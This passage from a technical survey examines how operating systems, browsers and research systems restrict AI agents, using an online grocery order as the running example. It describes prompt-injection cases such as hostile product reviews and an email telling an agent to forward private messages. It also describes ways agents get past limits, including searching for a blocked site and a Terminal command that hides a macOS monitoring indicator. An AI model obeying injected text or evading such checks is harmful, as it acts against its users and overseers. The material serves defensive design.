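The larger limitation is that AppFunctions covers only some of what an agent can do in apps. Google's *The intelligent OS making AI agents more helpful for Android apps* describes Gemini using AppFunctions for calendars, notes and to-do lists on phones from several manufacturers, and presents screen automation as the way to handle apps without a dedicated integration. Screen automation makes the agent more useful but weakens AppFunctions as a limit. If a developer leaves out a "place order" function to keep an assistant from ordering, the assistant can still place the order if it can open the app on a virtual display and tap the button.

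### macOS: choosing which apps an agent may control

Apple's changes are newer and were still in testing in early December 2026. Unlike Android's framework, they cover agents from any developer. In October, Apple announced that it would add controls to Full Disk Access, the setting that lets an app access nearly all of a Mac's files, citing AI agents as a reason (MacRumors, *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents*, 2026).

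A separate setting governs control of other apps. In macOS 27.2 it was a single switch named "Device Control and Data Access". Apple said the actions it allowed included sending email, recording the screen, monitoring the keyboard and controlling any app (relayed in Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). A user who wanted an agent to sort their mail had to allow all of these actions.

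The second beta of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November, split this switch in two:

- *Accessibility* is for assistive technology, such as screen readers. Developers of these apps can apply to Apple for an entitlement, a right that Apple grants to a particular app, to keep the simpler approval process for new installations.
- *System & App Protection Override* is for other apps that need to control apps or automate tasks, which includes most agents.

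Under the second setting, the user can choose which apps the agent may control, so an agent could control Mail but not Messages. The user can instead override the protections altogether. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, quotes Apple's warning that an app with this access can see every window, including background ones, and capture every keystroke. Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, describes the override dialog as huge, with many red "OK" buttons.

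The user can also require an app to ask every time it needs access, and a menu bar indicator appears while one app controls another through this setting. The indicator doesn't prevent anything, so it helps only if the user is watching and understands what the agent is doing. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that some early testers found the indicator annoying for tools they already trusted, and within a day somebody had published a Terminal command that hides it. An agent with access to Terminal could presumably run the same command.

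Apple made similar changes to file access. Users can now give an app access to particular protected folders instead of the whole disk. In the third beta, when an app requests access to the folder holding the user's email or messages, a prompt shows the number of items inside and the date of the oldest. According to Neto (2026), in *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app*, the prompt also states that the app will be able to read, change, delete and export everything there, including messages that arrive later. This tells users much more clearly how much access they are giving, though they must still allow full access to that folder or none. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, would like a read-only option, which doesn't exist.

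Tsai also points out that an app can't tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has granted. Its developer has to explain in the app or its documentation which folders to select. A user who isn't sure may well grant too much access, since granting too little can make the app fail for no visible reason.

The two kinds of access also overlap because, as Tsai notes, an app that controls other apps can reach some of their data indirectly. An agent without permission for the Mail folder can still read email by opening messages on screen if it is allowed to control Mail.

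The agent still works inside the user's session, with the same apps and logins, rather than on a display or account of its own. For the grocery task, the user would probably have to let the agent control a browser. macOS treats the browser as one app, so the approval would cover the shop, the user's bank and every other site where the user is signed in.

The new choices apply only to new requests, so an agent that a user gave broad access through the single switch in macOS 27.2 keeps that access after the update. Viticci points out that Apple's own assistant, Siri, has comparable access to the user's data but doesn't go through the same approval process or appear in the Full Disk Access list.

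People who run agents have complained about the extra dialogs. Tsai quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who wanted fewer permission alerts so that agents could work on a Mac "without constant babysitting", and who pointed out that his machine had no data to protect. The broad override remains available for cases like his. Viticci argues that the narrower options may increase the use of agents from companies such as Meta and OpenAI, because people who don't fully trust them can now give them less access.

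### Windows: a separate account for the agent

Microsoft chose the user account, an older unit of protection. In Windows, an agent can have its own account and permissions, separate from those of the person it works for. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) compares sharing a file with an agent to sharing it with a family member or coworker who uses the same computer.

Windows does this with an access control list, which is attached to a file or folder and records what each account may do with it. The list corresponds to one column of the table that Anderson's panel imagined. When an agent tries to open a file, Windows looks up the agent's account in the list. No model is involved in the decision, so text on a page can't change it.

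The agent works in an *agent workspace*, which in the preview is a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It can click and type there while the user does something else, and its view of the user's desktop is limited. Microsoft says this is more efficient than a full virtual machine and has committed to treating the underlying boundaries as security boundaries, which means it will fix flaws that allow them to be crossed. Any agent that integrates with Windows must be signed by a trusted source so that Microsoft can block it if it turns out to be malicious.

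According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the agent can by default use every app installed for all users of the computer. Installing apps only for particular accounts can limit this access. The agent can also open any folder that all signed-in accounts can open, and it can request access to six of the user's own folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.

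In the earliest preview, turning on the agent features gave agents read and write access to all six folders. Later preview builds ask the user first and offer three settings for each agent: always allow, ask every time, or never allow. Each setting still applies to all six folders together, so a user who wants an agent to read a shopping list in Documents must also let it change or delete the family photos in Pictures. Microsoft says an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Settings for each agent are a step towards that, but "always allow" has no time limit.

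A separate account should also keep the agent out of the user's website logins, at least at first. Browsers normally store the cookies that keep a user signed in outside those six folders, in a part of the user's profile that the agent's account shouldn't be able to read, so the agent would start without access to the grocery shop. But the task requires the user's shop account, so somebody has to sign in. After that, the shop's server receives ordinary requests from a signed-in customer, even though Windows can still distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

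Microsoft says Copilot Actions, its own agent for these workspaces, "may request additional user approval" for sensitive actions or important decisions. Windows itself doesn't control whether a purchase needs approval. The user can watch the agent and take over at any time.

When Microsoft updated its documentation in December 2025, the workspace and Copilot Actions were experimental previews for Windows Insiders, the people who test early versions of Windows. Both were off by default. Only an administrator could turn them on, and doing so enabled them for all users of the computer.

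### Chrome: limits by website, and a second model

Chrome's design is the most elaborate of the four and relies most on models. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) assumes that the model planning the agent's steps is inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection because it reads web pages. The design's other parts are meant to limit what a misled planner can do.

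Browsers already impose separation between sites on scripts, and one part of Chrome's design extends this separation to agents. An *origin* is roughly a website, identified by the protocol, host name and port in its address. For each session, Chrome keeps two lists of origins, called *Agent Origin Sets*. The agent may read content from *read-only* origins, and may read, click and type on *read-writable* ones. If a page contains a frame, such as an advert, from an origin on neither list, Chrome doesn't show that frame to the model.

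The planner can't add an origin by itself. When it proposes visiting a new one, a separate gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the user's task, without seeing any untrusted web content. Chrome applies a similar check when a page tries to send the agent elsewhere. When the model writes an address itself, Chrome permits only known, public addresses, because a misled model could leak private information by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

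If all these controls work, information from the listed sites can go only to the sites where the agent may write. That prevents a shop's page from sending the agent to an unrelated bank, but the agent can still leak data through a listed site. If it may read the user's email and write to the shop, a misled agent could copy a private message into a public product review, where the attacker could read it.

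Chrome's first version was also simpler than the design. It tracked only the read-writable set because Google wanted to learn how the limits would interfere with real tasks. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again listed the restriction to relevant origins among Chrome's protections but didn't mention a separate read-only list.

The other main part is the *User Alignment Critic*, a second model built with Gemini that checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page. If it rejects the action, it returns feedback and the planner tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

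Withholding the page from the critic makes the correlated errors discussed in the last section less likely, because a highlighted button or hostile review that misleads the planner never reaches the critic directly. It can still influence the critic indirectly if the metadata includes anything the misled planner wrote. The critic also has less information. In the grocery task, it should be able to veto a proposal to edit the delivery address, because the user didn't ask for that. A proposal to press "Continue" is harder to judge, because the critic can't see the page that determines whether the button leads to the next page or starts a subscription.

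Finally, Chrome asks the user to confirm certain actions. Some of these confirmations follow fixed rules, while others depend on a model noticing that the moment has come:

| Question | How Chrome decides |
|---|---|
| Is this a banking, medical or other listed sensitive site? | Fixed list; the user must confirm before the agent goes there |
| Does the agent want to sign in with a saved password? | The user must confirm; the model has no direct access to the password |
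| May the agent open an address that it wrote itself? | Fixed rule: known, public addresses only |
| Is a new site relevant to the task? | A model judges; the browser can then enforce the result |
| Does the proposed action serve the user's goal? | Model judgement by the critic |
| Does the page contain a prompt injection? | Model judgement by a classifier that checks each page |
| Is this action a purchase, a message or otherwise consequential? | At least partly a model judgement; the user confirms or completes the step |

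The last row matters most for the grocery task, and Google's two accounts of it differ. Berschadski writes that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Parker writes more cautiously that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, and that Google is still improving how well it catches unusual cases. They could both be correct if Chrome always asks for approval once it recognises a purchase, but it would not ask about a purchase it failed to recognise.

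Google tests these layers with an automated system that builds malicious sites and tries to derail the agent. Its engineers use the attack success rate to judge changes. Parker gives no figures, so his account doesn't show how much each layer contributes. Google pays researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the boundaries.

Auto browse, the Chrome feature that uses this agent, was available to Google's business customers by August 2026 and has since begun rolling out to phones, according to Android Central's *Gemini's browsing takeover is rolling out in Chrome for Android*. The user can follow its steps in a log and interrupt it, and Chrome's history marks the pages it visited in the background.

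### Permission to browse is also permission to buy

All four platforms can keep the grocery agent out of places where it has no business. They have much more trouble inside the place where it does. Let $u(a)$ be the unit an action $a$ belongs to, such as an app or a website. If a platform decides only by unit, then for any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$u(a) = u(b) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{allow}(a) = \text{allow}(b)$$

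Adding milk to the cart and starting a paid subscription both happen in the grocery app. A platform that grants an agent permission per app must allow both or refuse both, and refusing both stops the agent from adding the milk.

| Platform | Smallest unit for the grocery task | What the unit also contains |
|---|---|---|
| Android Computer Control | The grocery app | Subscriptions, the saved address, payment cards, closing the account |
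| macOS 27.3 beta | The browser, if the shop has no Mac app | All of that, at every site where the user is signed in |
| Windows agent workspace | An app available to the agent's account | All of that, once somebody has signed in to the shop |
| Chrome auto browse | The shop's origin | All of that, unless the critic or a confirmation stops it |

Chrome's distinction between reading and writing does not separate browsing from buying. The agent has to click to open the order history or add milk, so the shop must be on the read-writable list from the start. The hostile review is on the same origin as the order form, so no rule about origins can keep the review away from the agent while letting it use the shop.

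Asking the user every time whether the agent may use the grocery app doesn't separate the grocery order from the subscription or the new address either. The user wants groceries and will agree. The dialog appears before the agent has chosen any items or read any reviews, so the user can't yet know about the other two.

Checkout is a better time to pause, and Gemini on Android and auto browse in Chrome both aim to pause then. The user's confirmation covers the order but not necessarily the agent's earlier actions. If the agent edited the address saved as "Home" several steps earlier, the user would still see the right items, a total under $60 and the familiar "Home" label, and might confirm the order without noticing the change.

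To allow the milk purchase and refuse the subscription, a check has to work with operations inside the app, such as "place an order for $47 to this street address". Developers can supply these operations through AppFunctions, but most apps give the platform only a tap and an image of the screen, so somebody has to infer the operation from the screen or from the request that the app sends to its server.

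## Checking clicks and requests against written rules

To enforce "spend at most $60", a monitor needs an amount to compare with 60, but a tap doesn't contain one. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) illustrate this semantic gap with a rule that lets an agent click only at the point (246, 1023). The rule is useless because what lies at that point depends on the website, the state of the page and the screen's resolution. A rule about a larger action, such as opening a website, can also fail. When the team blocked a browser agent from going directly to the forum Hacker News, the agent searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

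*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes the gap to missing layers. On an ordinary computer, the operating system works with processes and files, so it can control which files a browser may write. The browser works with websites, so it can control which cookies each site receives. An agent turns a user's instruction straight into taps and commands, with no layer in between that defines "one grocery order" as a unit to which a rule could apply. Researchers have tried to add that layer in the app's code, in the elements on a page, and in the requests that a click sends to a server.

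### From a tap to the app's code

When someone taps a button such as "Place order," the app runs code called an event handler, which determines what the button does regardless of its label or position. Gong and colleagues built their access-control system, CSAgent, around these handlers, treating each one as a function that an agent can be allowed or forbidden to use.

CSAgent does most of its work before any agent runs. A developer gives its tools the app's source code. A language model finds the event handlers and the screen elements they belong to, and a conventional analysis program traces what other code each handler calls. The model then classifies each function as harmless, dangerous, or safe only under certain conditions. For each conditional function, it predicts why a user might want it and writes separate rules for each intent. The developer can review and correct the result.

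Separate rules are useful because the same function can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. In an example from Gong and colleagues, an agent clearing temporary files may delete a file only if it is in a temporary folder and old enough. An agent deleting one particular file may do so only if the user named that file and the system doesn't depend on it.

While the agent is working, an operating system service enforces the rules:

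1. A language model reads the user's request and picks the matching intents from the developer's list. It does this once per task, while the agent is starting to plan.
2. When the agent proposes a tap, the service looks up the coordinates in the tree of on-screen elements. It finds the element's app, class and identifier, which point to a function.
3. The service retrieves the rules for that function and intent.
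4. It compares each rule with current values, such as the recipient that the user named. If every rule holds, the tap goes ahead. If not, the service asks the user or gives the agent a hint about what was wrong.

Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent with agents that use tools, commands and phone screens. They compared it with an agent that writes its rules during the task.

| Benchmark | How the agent acts | Attack success, no protection | Rules written during the task | CSAgent |
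|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool calls | 47.18% | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| AgentBench | Commands | not tested | 1.00% | 0.11% |
| AndroidWorld | Phone screen | not tested | 5.09% | 1.21% |

For the phone result, the researchers paired users' requests with actions that didn't fit them and counted how many of these actions the rules let through. They didn't attack a working agent. After one round of corrections to the rules, CSAgent blocked every attack on AgentBench and AndroidWorld, but this reveals little about how well it would block new attacks, because the corrections were based on where the rules had failed.

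CSAgent's two headline figures, 99.36% of attacks blocked and 6.83% extra delay, look better than ordinary averages would. The first comes from a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the worst benchmark. The delay was under 5% on AgentBench and AndroidWorld but 48.46% on AgentDojo, so an ordinary average of the three would be at least 16%. CSAgent also reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed under attack from 53.75% to 35.48%, mainly because the researchers classed email and web content as untrusted and CSAgent stopped actions that depended on it. Each stop ended the task in the test, but a real user could have approved the action.

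For the grocery task, CSAgent could recognise the tap on "Place order" from the button's handler, but it would still need the order's total. Its rules can use values from the user's request, system interfaces, system commands, a function's parameters or the agent's history. A tap has no parameter for a total, so somebody would have to write a command that gets the total from the app. The tools also need the app's source code, which few people outside the shop would have.

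### Rules for elements on a page

A browser receives a web page as a tree of elements, so an outsider can write rules about those elements without the site's source code. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) does this with permissions that pair a resource with an action. For example, pairing `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with *read* lets an agent see a calendar for June 2026.

AC4A works out which resources an action needs and subtracts whatever the agent's permissions already cover. If $N$ is the set of needed resources and $G_1, \dots, G_k$ are the sets that the user has granted for that kind of action, then

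$$\text{allow} \iff N \setminus (G_1 \cup \dots \cup G_k) = \varnothing$$

If an action needs permission for both June and July but the agent has it only for June, AC4A refuses the action and shows the user that permission for July is missing.

AC4A applies the same permissions whether the agent calls an API or uses a web page. For an API, the app's developer supplies a function that derives the needed permissions from each call. For a web page, someone writes a configuration file that matches the page's elements to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over each element the agent has no permission for. It repeats this whenever the page or the permissions change.

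Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the June calendar, the agent could see June but not July, and the button for saving a new event stayed covered. On Expedia, it could search for flights but needed another permission to book a particular one. Sharma and Grossman didn't measure attack success or overhead, so the argument for AC4A is based on its design.

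AC4A leaves elements visible and usable if the configuration file doesn't mention them, so at the grocery shop, the agent could press a "Start free trial" button that the file's author overlooked. AC4A also can't yet limit amounts. Sharma and Grossman explain that "checkout under 200 USD" would have to be a separate type of resource from "checkout". They wrote the Outlook file without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break such a file at any time.

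*Prismata* (Villa, Tan et al., 2026) avoids handwritten files by having language models label the page when the agent arrives. But these models have to read the page to tell what a click will do, so an attacker's text there could mislead them just as it misleads the agent.

Prismata shows the labelling model only a small part of the page at a time. For each button, link or field, the model receives the user's task and the chain of enclosing elements from the top of the page down to that element, then decides whether the task needs it. For the shop's "Edit address" button, the chain might run through "Account settings" and "Saved addresses". The hostile review is elsewhere on the page, so it can't affect the decision.

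A second procedure labels content by who wrote it: the site's developer, its users, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an outsider such as an advertiser. It works down from the top of the page, showing the model each element and whatever encloses it, but not what the element contains. When the model reaches a section headed "Reviews", Prismata labels everything inside as user content without showing it to the model. No element can receive a more trusted label than the element that encloses it. The idea comes from the Biba model of 1977, which stops less trusted data from altering more trusted data.

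Another model, which receives only the task, decides which of these sources the agent needs. Ordinary code then removes the other content from what the agent receives. If the task does require reviews, the agent can read them but not click on anything inside them. When the two labelling procedures disagree about an element $e$, the stricter result applies:

$$\text{cap}(e) = \min\big(\text{cap}_{\text{task}}(e),\ \text{cap}_{\text{origin}}(e)\big)$$

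The code also checks every action the agent proposes and rejects any that exceeds this limit. To mislead both procedures, an attacker would have to place text in the chain above a useful button, with no heading or other cue before the text to reveal its source. Villa and colleagues searched 5,664 pages for such places. Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, 1.2% enclosed something an agent could click or fill in, and only 94 of those had no cue before them. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, leaving 15 buttons, fields and similar controls. Models did the labelling in this survey too, so the counts include any labelling errors.

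In tests with three kinds of malicious pop-up on working copies of websites, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. With no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. On a separate set of 20 tasks, attacks adapted to Prismata failed every time, compared with success rates of 65% to 100% without it.

The labelling adds time and cost. For a set of 20 tasks, requests to models took about 4,130 seconds in total, compared with 1,650 for the agent alone, although Prismata makes some requests in parallel. Reusing earlier labels limited the increase in cost to about half, from $1.11 to $1.62. Prismata works only on text, so an agent that uses screenshots would need the same limits applied to the image.

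Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, objects that if a model infers the labels, the system again relies on a model's judgement. Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element, which browsers don't do. If an advertising company's script writes a banner into the shop's page, the browser treats the banner as the shop's own, and so would Chrome's limits on which sites an agent may read. On 1,270 real pages, the browser misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements in this way.

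INTACT limits an agent to the actions that each kind of interface element allows, and asks the user before the agent acts on a third party's element. In Iqbal's tests, 12.8% of attacks got past the model with INTACT, compared with 73.1% for a conventional agent. With INTACT, the attacks that got past the model could at most produce a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

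However, the record of scripts would probably not catch the hostile grocery review. Shops usually deliver reviews from their own servers, and Iqbal assumes that anything a site's own server sends is trustworthy. Prismata could recognise the review from the heading above it. INTACT would have to rely on its other protection, in which the model assesses each element separately and so doesn't see the review's text when deciding about the address button.

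### Rules for requests to the server

A click on a website can't place an order until the browser sends a request to the shop's server. CELLMATE, a browser extension built by Meng and colleagues, checks these requests without needing to identify the button the agent pressed or read its label.

To check requests against written rules, a system needs to know what each request means. Meng and colleagues propose an *agent sitemap*, a file in which a site's developers list and name its requests. In their Amazon example, the requests include `ViewCart`, `UpdateCart`, and `PlaceOrder`, which the final checkout button sends. Developers or other trusted people then use these names to write policies, such as one that allows `PlaceOrder` only if the total is at or below a maximum.

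When the user gives the agent a task, a language model works out which websites it involves and picks the smallest set of policies that covers it. If a policy has a blank for a maximum, the model fills it in from the user's description of the task. The model receives only that description and the policies' descriptions, so nothing on a web page can influence it. The user confirms the selection, which stays fixed until the user changes it. The extension then allows or refuses each request by looking it up in a table and, for a policy with a maximum, running a short function.

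The function for the spending limit needs the order total, which Amazon's order request doesn't include. CELLMATE reads the total from the checkout page and keeps the latest value, because the browser closes that page before sending the order. This makes the page part of the trusted computing base, even though CELLMATE checks the request. If the agent changes a quantity and presses the order button before the page updates, the check might use the old total. CELLMATE slows down rapid actions to reduce this risk, but Meng and colleagues say that a full solution needs help from the website. CELLMATE can also count requests, so that an agent with a $50 limit can't place two orders of $49.

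The CELLMATE paper tested enforcement by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. The user's task was to comment on or upvote an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, so the policies allowed only reading and writing issues. Twelve scripts then tried actions such as deleting a project or giving an attacker access, and CELLMATE blocked them all. Because the scripts didn't depend on persuading a model, a more persuasive attack wouldn't change this result.

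All 12 attacks needed a request that the policies didn't allow. CELLMATE doesn't check what an agent writes in a comment, so a misled agent could still post private information in one. It also doesn't cover requests missing from the sitemap or WebSockets, the connections that many sites use for live updates. CELLMATE added little overhead. Page navigation took 7% to 15% longer, depending on the size of the sitemap, and the extension used about 25 MB of memory.

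The grocery user would get this protection only on the shop's website. The shop's phone app sends its requests directly to the server, so a browser extension never receives them. A similar monitor for the app would need support built into the app or a way to intercept and decrypt its requests.

### The grocery order at both levels

Suppose the agent uses the shop's website, and someone has described both the page and its requests correctly.

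| The agent tries to | Check on the element | Check on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Read the milk's product page | Can remove the reviews and keep the price | Can allow or refuse the page, but not the reviews alone |
| Add the milk | A button in the milk's product listing; allow | "Update cart"; allow |
| Change the saved address | A button in the account settings, which the task doesn't need; disable | "Change address", which no policy for this task allows; refuse |
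| Place the order | A button, with the total elsewhere on the page | "Place order", with the total read from the page and compared with $60 |

Checking elements works better against the hostile review, because it may hide the review from the agent, but checking requests is more reliable against the action the review asks for. The shop might let customers change an address in the account settings, at checkout and in a pop-up. A rule about elements has to recognise all of these controls, while a single rule about requests can cover them if they all send the same request. The request rule would cover only the browser, though. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that commands, scripts and programming interfaces can often produce the same change as a click.

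Both checks can miss the subscription. Suppose the checkout page has a box, already ticked, for a free month of delivery that will later cost $8 a month. Blocking clicks on the box wouldn't help, because the agent doesn't have to touch it. The order request would contain the user's groceries, a total of $47 and a field that starts the trial. The spending rule would allow the request, since the trial costs nothing today. A rule could stop the trial by requiring that field to be off, but only if the rule's writer knew the field existed.

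### Who writes the rule

Somebody has to provide that kind of knowledge, and the four main systems get it from different people.

| System | What someone must supply for each app or site | What happens to something nobody described | Can it enforce the $60 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAgent | Source code, and rules that a model drafts from it | The service asks the user or has the agent replan | Yes, if it can obtain the total |
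| AC4A | A file that maps elements to permissions | It stays visible and usable | Not yet |
| Prismata | Nothing; models label each page | A model judges it from its place on the page | No; its labels don't cover amounts |
| CELLMATE | A sitemap and a set of policies | It gets no added protection | Yes, using the total on the page |

Developers know what their buttons and requests do, and they can review and correct a rule once for all users. But they don't know that a particular user wants to spend at most $60. A policy that a model generates from that user's instructions can include the limit. In permission-screen tests by Wang and colleagues, the fixed-policy verifier wrote such policies, specifying the operations, resources, scope and recipients the task required and how long access should last. It sometimes helped little, partly because it had no information about the options on the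 page.

Policies written for each task are also inconsistent. Gong and colleagues had a model generate policies for the same functions several times, at the setting that should make its output vary least. The policies' average similarity was 0.76, where 1 means identical. Their structure was more stable (0.91) than their meaning (0.60). Two people who ask for the same groceries could therefore get different protection, and nobody would have reviewed either version. In the CSAgent tests, rules written during the task also let more attacks through and roughly doubled the time that AgentDojo tasks took. CSAgent prepares its rules in advance, which lets it use a stronger reasoning model, and this may explain part of its advantage.

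In CELLMATE, developers write the policies, and a model only chooses among them and fills in values such as price limits. Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 tasks at shops, travel sites and code-hosting sites. Each model chose exactly the right policies for more than 94% of the tasks in every category. The 32 shopping tasks that also required values were harder, and the models got everything right in 81% to 97% of them. When the task was to create a wishlist and add a sofa costing less than $300, one model focused on the price and chose a policy for adding items to the *shopping cart* under a price limit. The user is supposed to catch such errors in the confirmation dialog, but the study didn't test whether people do.

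*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach on phones but makes the permissions temporary. Its system, AgentSentry, identifies the type of task the user is requesting and builds a small set of permissions from templates for that type. Each rule specifies an agent, a resource, an operation and the task it belongs to. AgentSentry blocks any action that no rule allows, and withdraws all the permissions when the task is complete.

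In Cai and colleagues' demonstration, a user asked an agent to register for an app, which required a code sent by email. AgentSentry allowed the agent to read email from the expected sender for a short time, but not to send any. The email contained the code and an instruction to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. The agent obeyed that instruction when it ran without AgentSentry. AgentSentry prevented it from forwarding anything but still let it read the code and finish registering. The demonstration covered a single scenario on an emulator, and Cai and colleagues report no success rates, so it isn't clear how often their templates would fit other requests.

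A template for the grocery task might let the agent read the order history, fill the cart and place one order. If the template also included "edit delivery details" because people sometimes need that at checkout, AgentSentry would let the agent follow the hostile review's instructions until the task ended.

None of these systems can detect that a rule is wrong. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a calendar app whose developer declares that a call needs permission for January, when the call returns events up to the middle of February. A user who has granted access to January would expose six weeks of appointments, and AC4A's log would show a correct decision.

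CSAgent has a formal proof that no unsafe operation takes place, but the proof doesn't rule out this problem either. For a function $f$ that needs conditions, an intent $i$ and the current values $c$, it defines safety as

$$\text{Safe}(f, i, c) \iff \text{every rule in } P_f(i) \text{ holds for } c$$

where $P_f(i)$ is the set of rules that somebody wrote for that function and intent. With this definition, the proof establishes that CSAgent follows its rules. If the rules for "Place order" don't mention the total, an order for $600 is safe by definition. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee correct or complete policies. They propose to improve them over time, using records of cases where users overrule a refusal or report an action that CSAgent should have blocked.

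A rule can also stop limiting an agent if the agent's own attempts determine what the rule allows. In AC4A's YOLO mode, a model works out what permission a refused action needed and grants it without asking the user. Sharma and Grossman say this mode isn't secure and provides only a record of what happened.

### Permission to see the screen

A monitor can refuse a tap before it changes anything in the shop or the user's account, but it can't retrieve a screenshot that the agent has already sent to a model on another company's servers. A user who asks for last week's groceries may not want that company to see a pregnancy test in the order history, or a message that appears at the top of the screen. Limits on what an agent can see therefore have to apply before the screenshot leaves the phone.

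Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAPED*, describe a filter for this purpose. They designed it to run on the phone, although in their tests it ran on other computers. At the start of a task, a small local model lists what the agent needs to see, in the form of an app, a subject and a type of subject, such as a person or an item. The filter then processes each screenshot:

1. It uses the app's identity to set a default. On settings pages and in games, everything stays visible. In galleries and maps, it hides images. In messages, contacts and feeds, it hides both text and images.
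2. It finds the separate pieces of text, icons and images on the screen.
3. It reveals hidden items that the task needs. For text, it looks for the subject's name or a related meaning. For images, it has a local vision model check whether the subject appears.
4. It replaces names with placeholders such as "PERSON_1" and sends the masked screenshot to the remote model. The user's request contains the same placeholders, so the agent can still match the two.

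To measure what still got out, Shen and colleagues planted private facts in apps and gave each fact a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3, with health, financial and legal facts at the top. Another model examined all the screenshots from a task. With $\lambda_i = 1$ if that model could find fact $i$, and 0 otherwise, the leakage is

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The sum leaves out facts that the task required. The researchers calculated leakage only for tasks that the agent completed, so a filter couldn't score well by hiding so much that the agent couldn't finish.

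| Filter, over 28 tasks | Leakage | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 0.893 |
| Replaces names and similar details in text | 0.752 | 0.911 |
| CAPED without the list of what the task needs | 0.028 | 0.321 |
| CAPED without the check that reveals needed items | 0.124 | 0.786 |
| Complete CAPED | 0.268 | 0.929 |

Replacing names did almost nothing, because much of the information was in pictures or could be inferred from what was on the screen. In one task, the agent had to find sunglasses in a test shop whose recommendations included pregnancy and baby products. The full version of CAPED hid the recommendations and left the sunglasses visible. Without the list of what the task needed, CAPED hid the shop's icon, so the agent couldn't open the app.

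These results come from a small set of tasks that the researchers designed themselves. On nine tasks in Gmail, Drive and Photos, leakage fell only from 0.433 to 0.347. On 116 ordinary phone tasks, the agent's success rate dropped from 66.4% to 55.2%, more often because the altered screenshots led it to take a different route or run out of steps than because of hidden buttons. The filter added about 5.7 seconds at the start of each task and 2.3 seconds to each step, for a total of 10.8 seconds per step.

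Some limits on page elements also restrict what an agent can see. AC4A hides elements before the agent gets the page, so it can, for example, keep July's appointments from the model if its configuration file is complete. Even then, a June event marked "weekly" reveals something about July. Prismata removes content to stop it from misleading the agent, not to protect privacy. Its labelling models must read parts of the page first, so if they run on another company's servers, those parts leave the user's computer before any content is removed.

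CAPED has the opposite gap because it doesn't try to stop prompt injection. Shen and colleagues assume that the remote model follows instructions properly but that its provider might keep or inspect what it receives. A hostile review that CAPED leaves visible can still mislead the agent.

CAPED would probably also reveal quite a lot during the grocery task. It works best when the user names what they want, but "Reorder what I bought last week" doesn't specify any items. CAPED handles requests like this, such as finding the latest order, by showing more of the app. Such requests accounted for much of the remaining leakage in the tests. If CAPED has no entry for the grocery app, it treats the app's screens as public and masks nothing. Shen and colleagues chose that default so that agents could keep working in unfamiliar apps. Hiding unknown screens would protect the order history, but might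 prevent the agent from finding last week's groceries.

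## Keeping untrusted screen content out of the agent's decisions

Suppose last week's bread is out of stock, and the user has allowed the agent to substitute another loaf. The rules allow any groceries from the shop if the total is under $60 and the order goes to the user's home. One seller has added a line to its product description telling AI assistants that its loaf is the closest match to any other bread. If the agent follows this line and orders the loaf, it presses a permitted button, sends a permitted request and stays within the budget. Every check in the previous section could pass, even though the seller's text determined which bread the agent chose.

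*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case that is easier to analyse. Bob runs an online shop and asks an agent to copy a customer's review, word for word, into a product's Description field. The review contains a sentence asking the agent to paste the review into the product's title instead. Bob's permission covers both fields, but it doesn't let the review's author choose between them. Prismata, which filters page elements, leaves this gap when a task requires the agent to read a review, because the review may steer the agent towards any control that Prismata left enabled.

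Narrower permissions help only if the user knows the right choice in advance, and the grocery user deliberately left the choice of loaf open. A monitor can't directly detect the review's influence either because, as Schneider explained, it can't compare runs. The designs below never give the review to the model that chooses the action, so the choice can't depend on what the review contains and nobody has to compare runs.

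They build on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. It splits an assistant into a *privileged* model, which plans and acts but never reads untrusted content, and a *quarantined* model, which reads untrusted content but can't act. The split is fairly natural for an agent that calls software tools, because an email arrives as a separate piece of data that software can withhold from the privileged model. A screenshot is harder to divide, since the review and the "Save" button are in the same image.

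### Planning the whole task before seeing the screen

The strictest solution is to keep all screen content from the planner. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL, an earlier two-model design for agents that call tools. Their planner receives the user's request and a list of functions, then writes a program for the entire task. An interpreter runs the program, which calls the quarantined model whenever it needs something from the screen, but the planner never receives that model's answers.

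Since the planner can't look, it has to anticipate what the screen might show. Foerster and colleagues instruct it to build its programs from three kinds of step:

1. *Observe.* The quarantined model describes the current screen.
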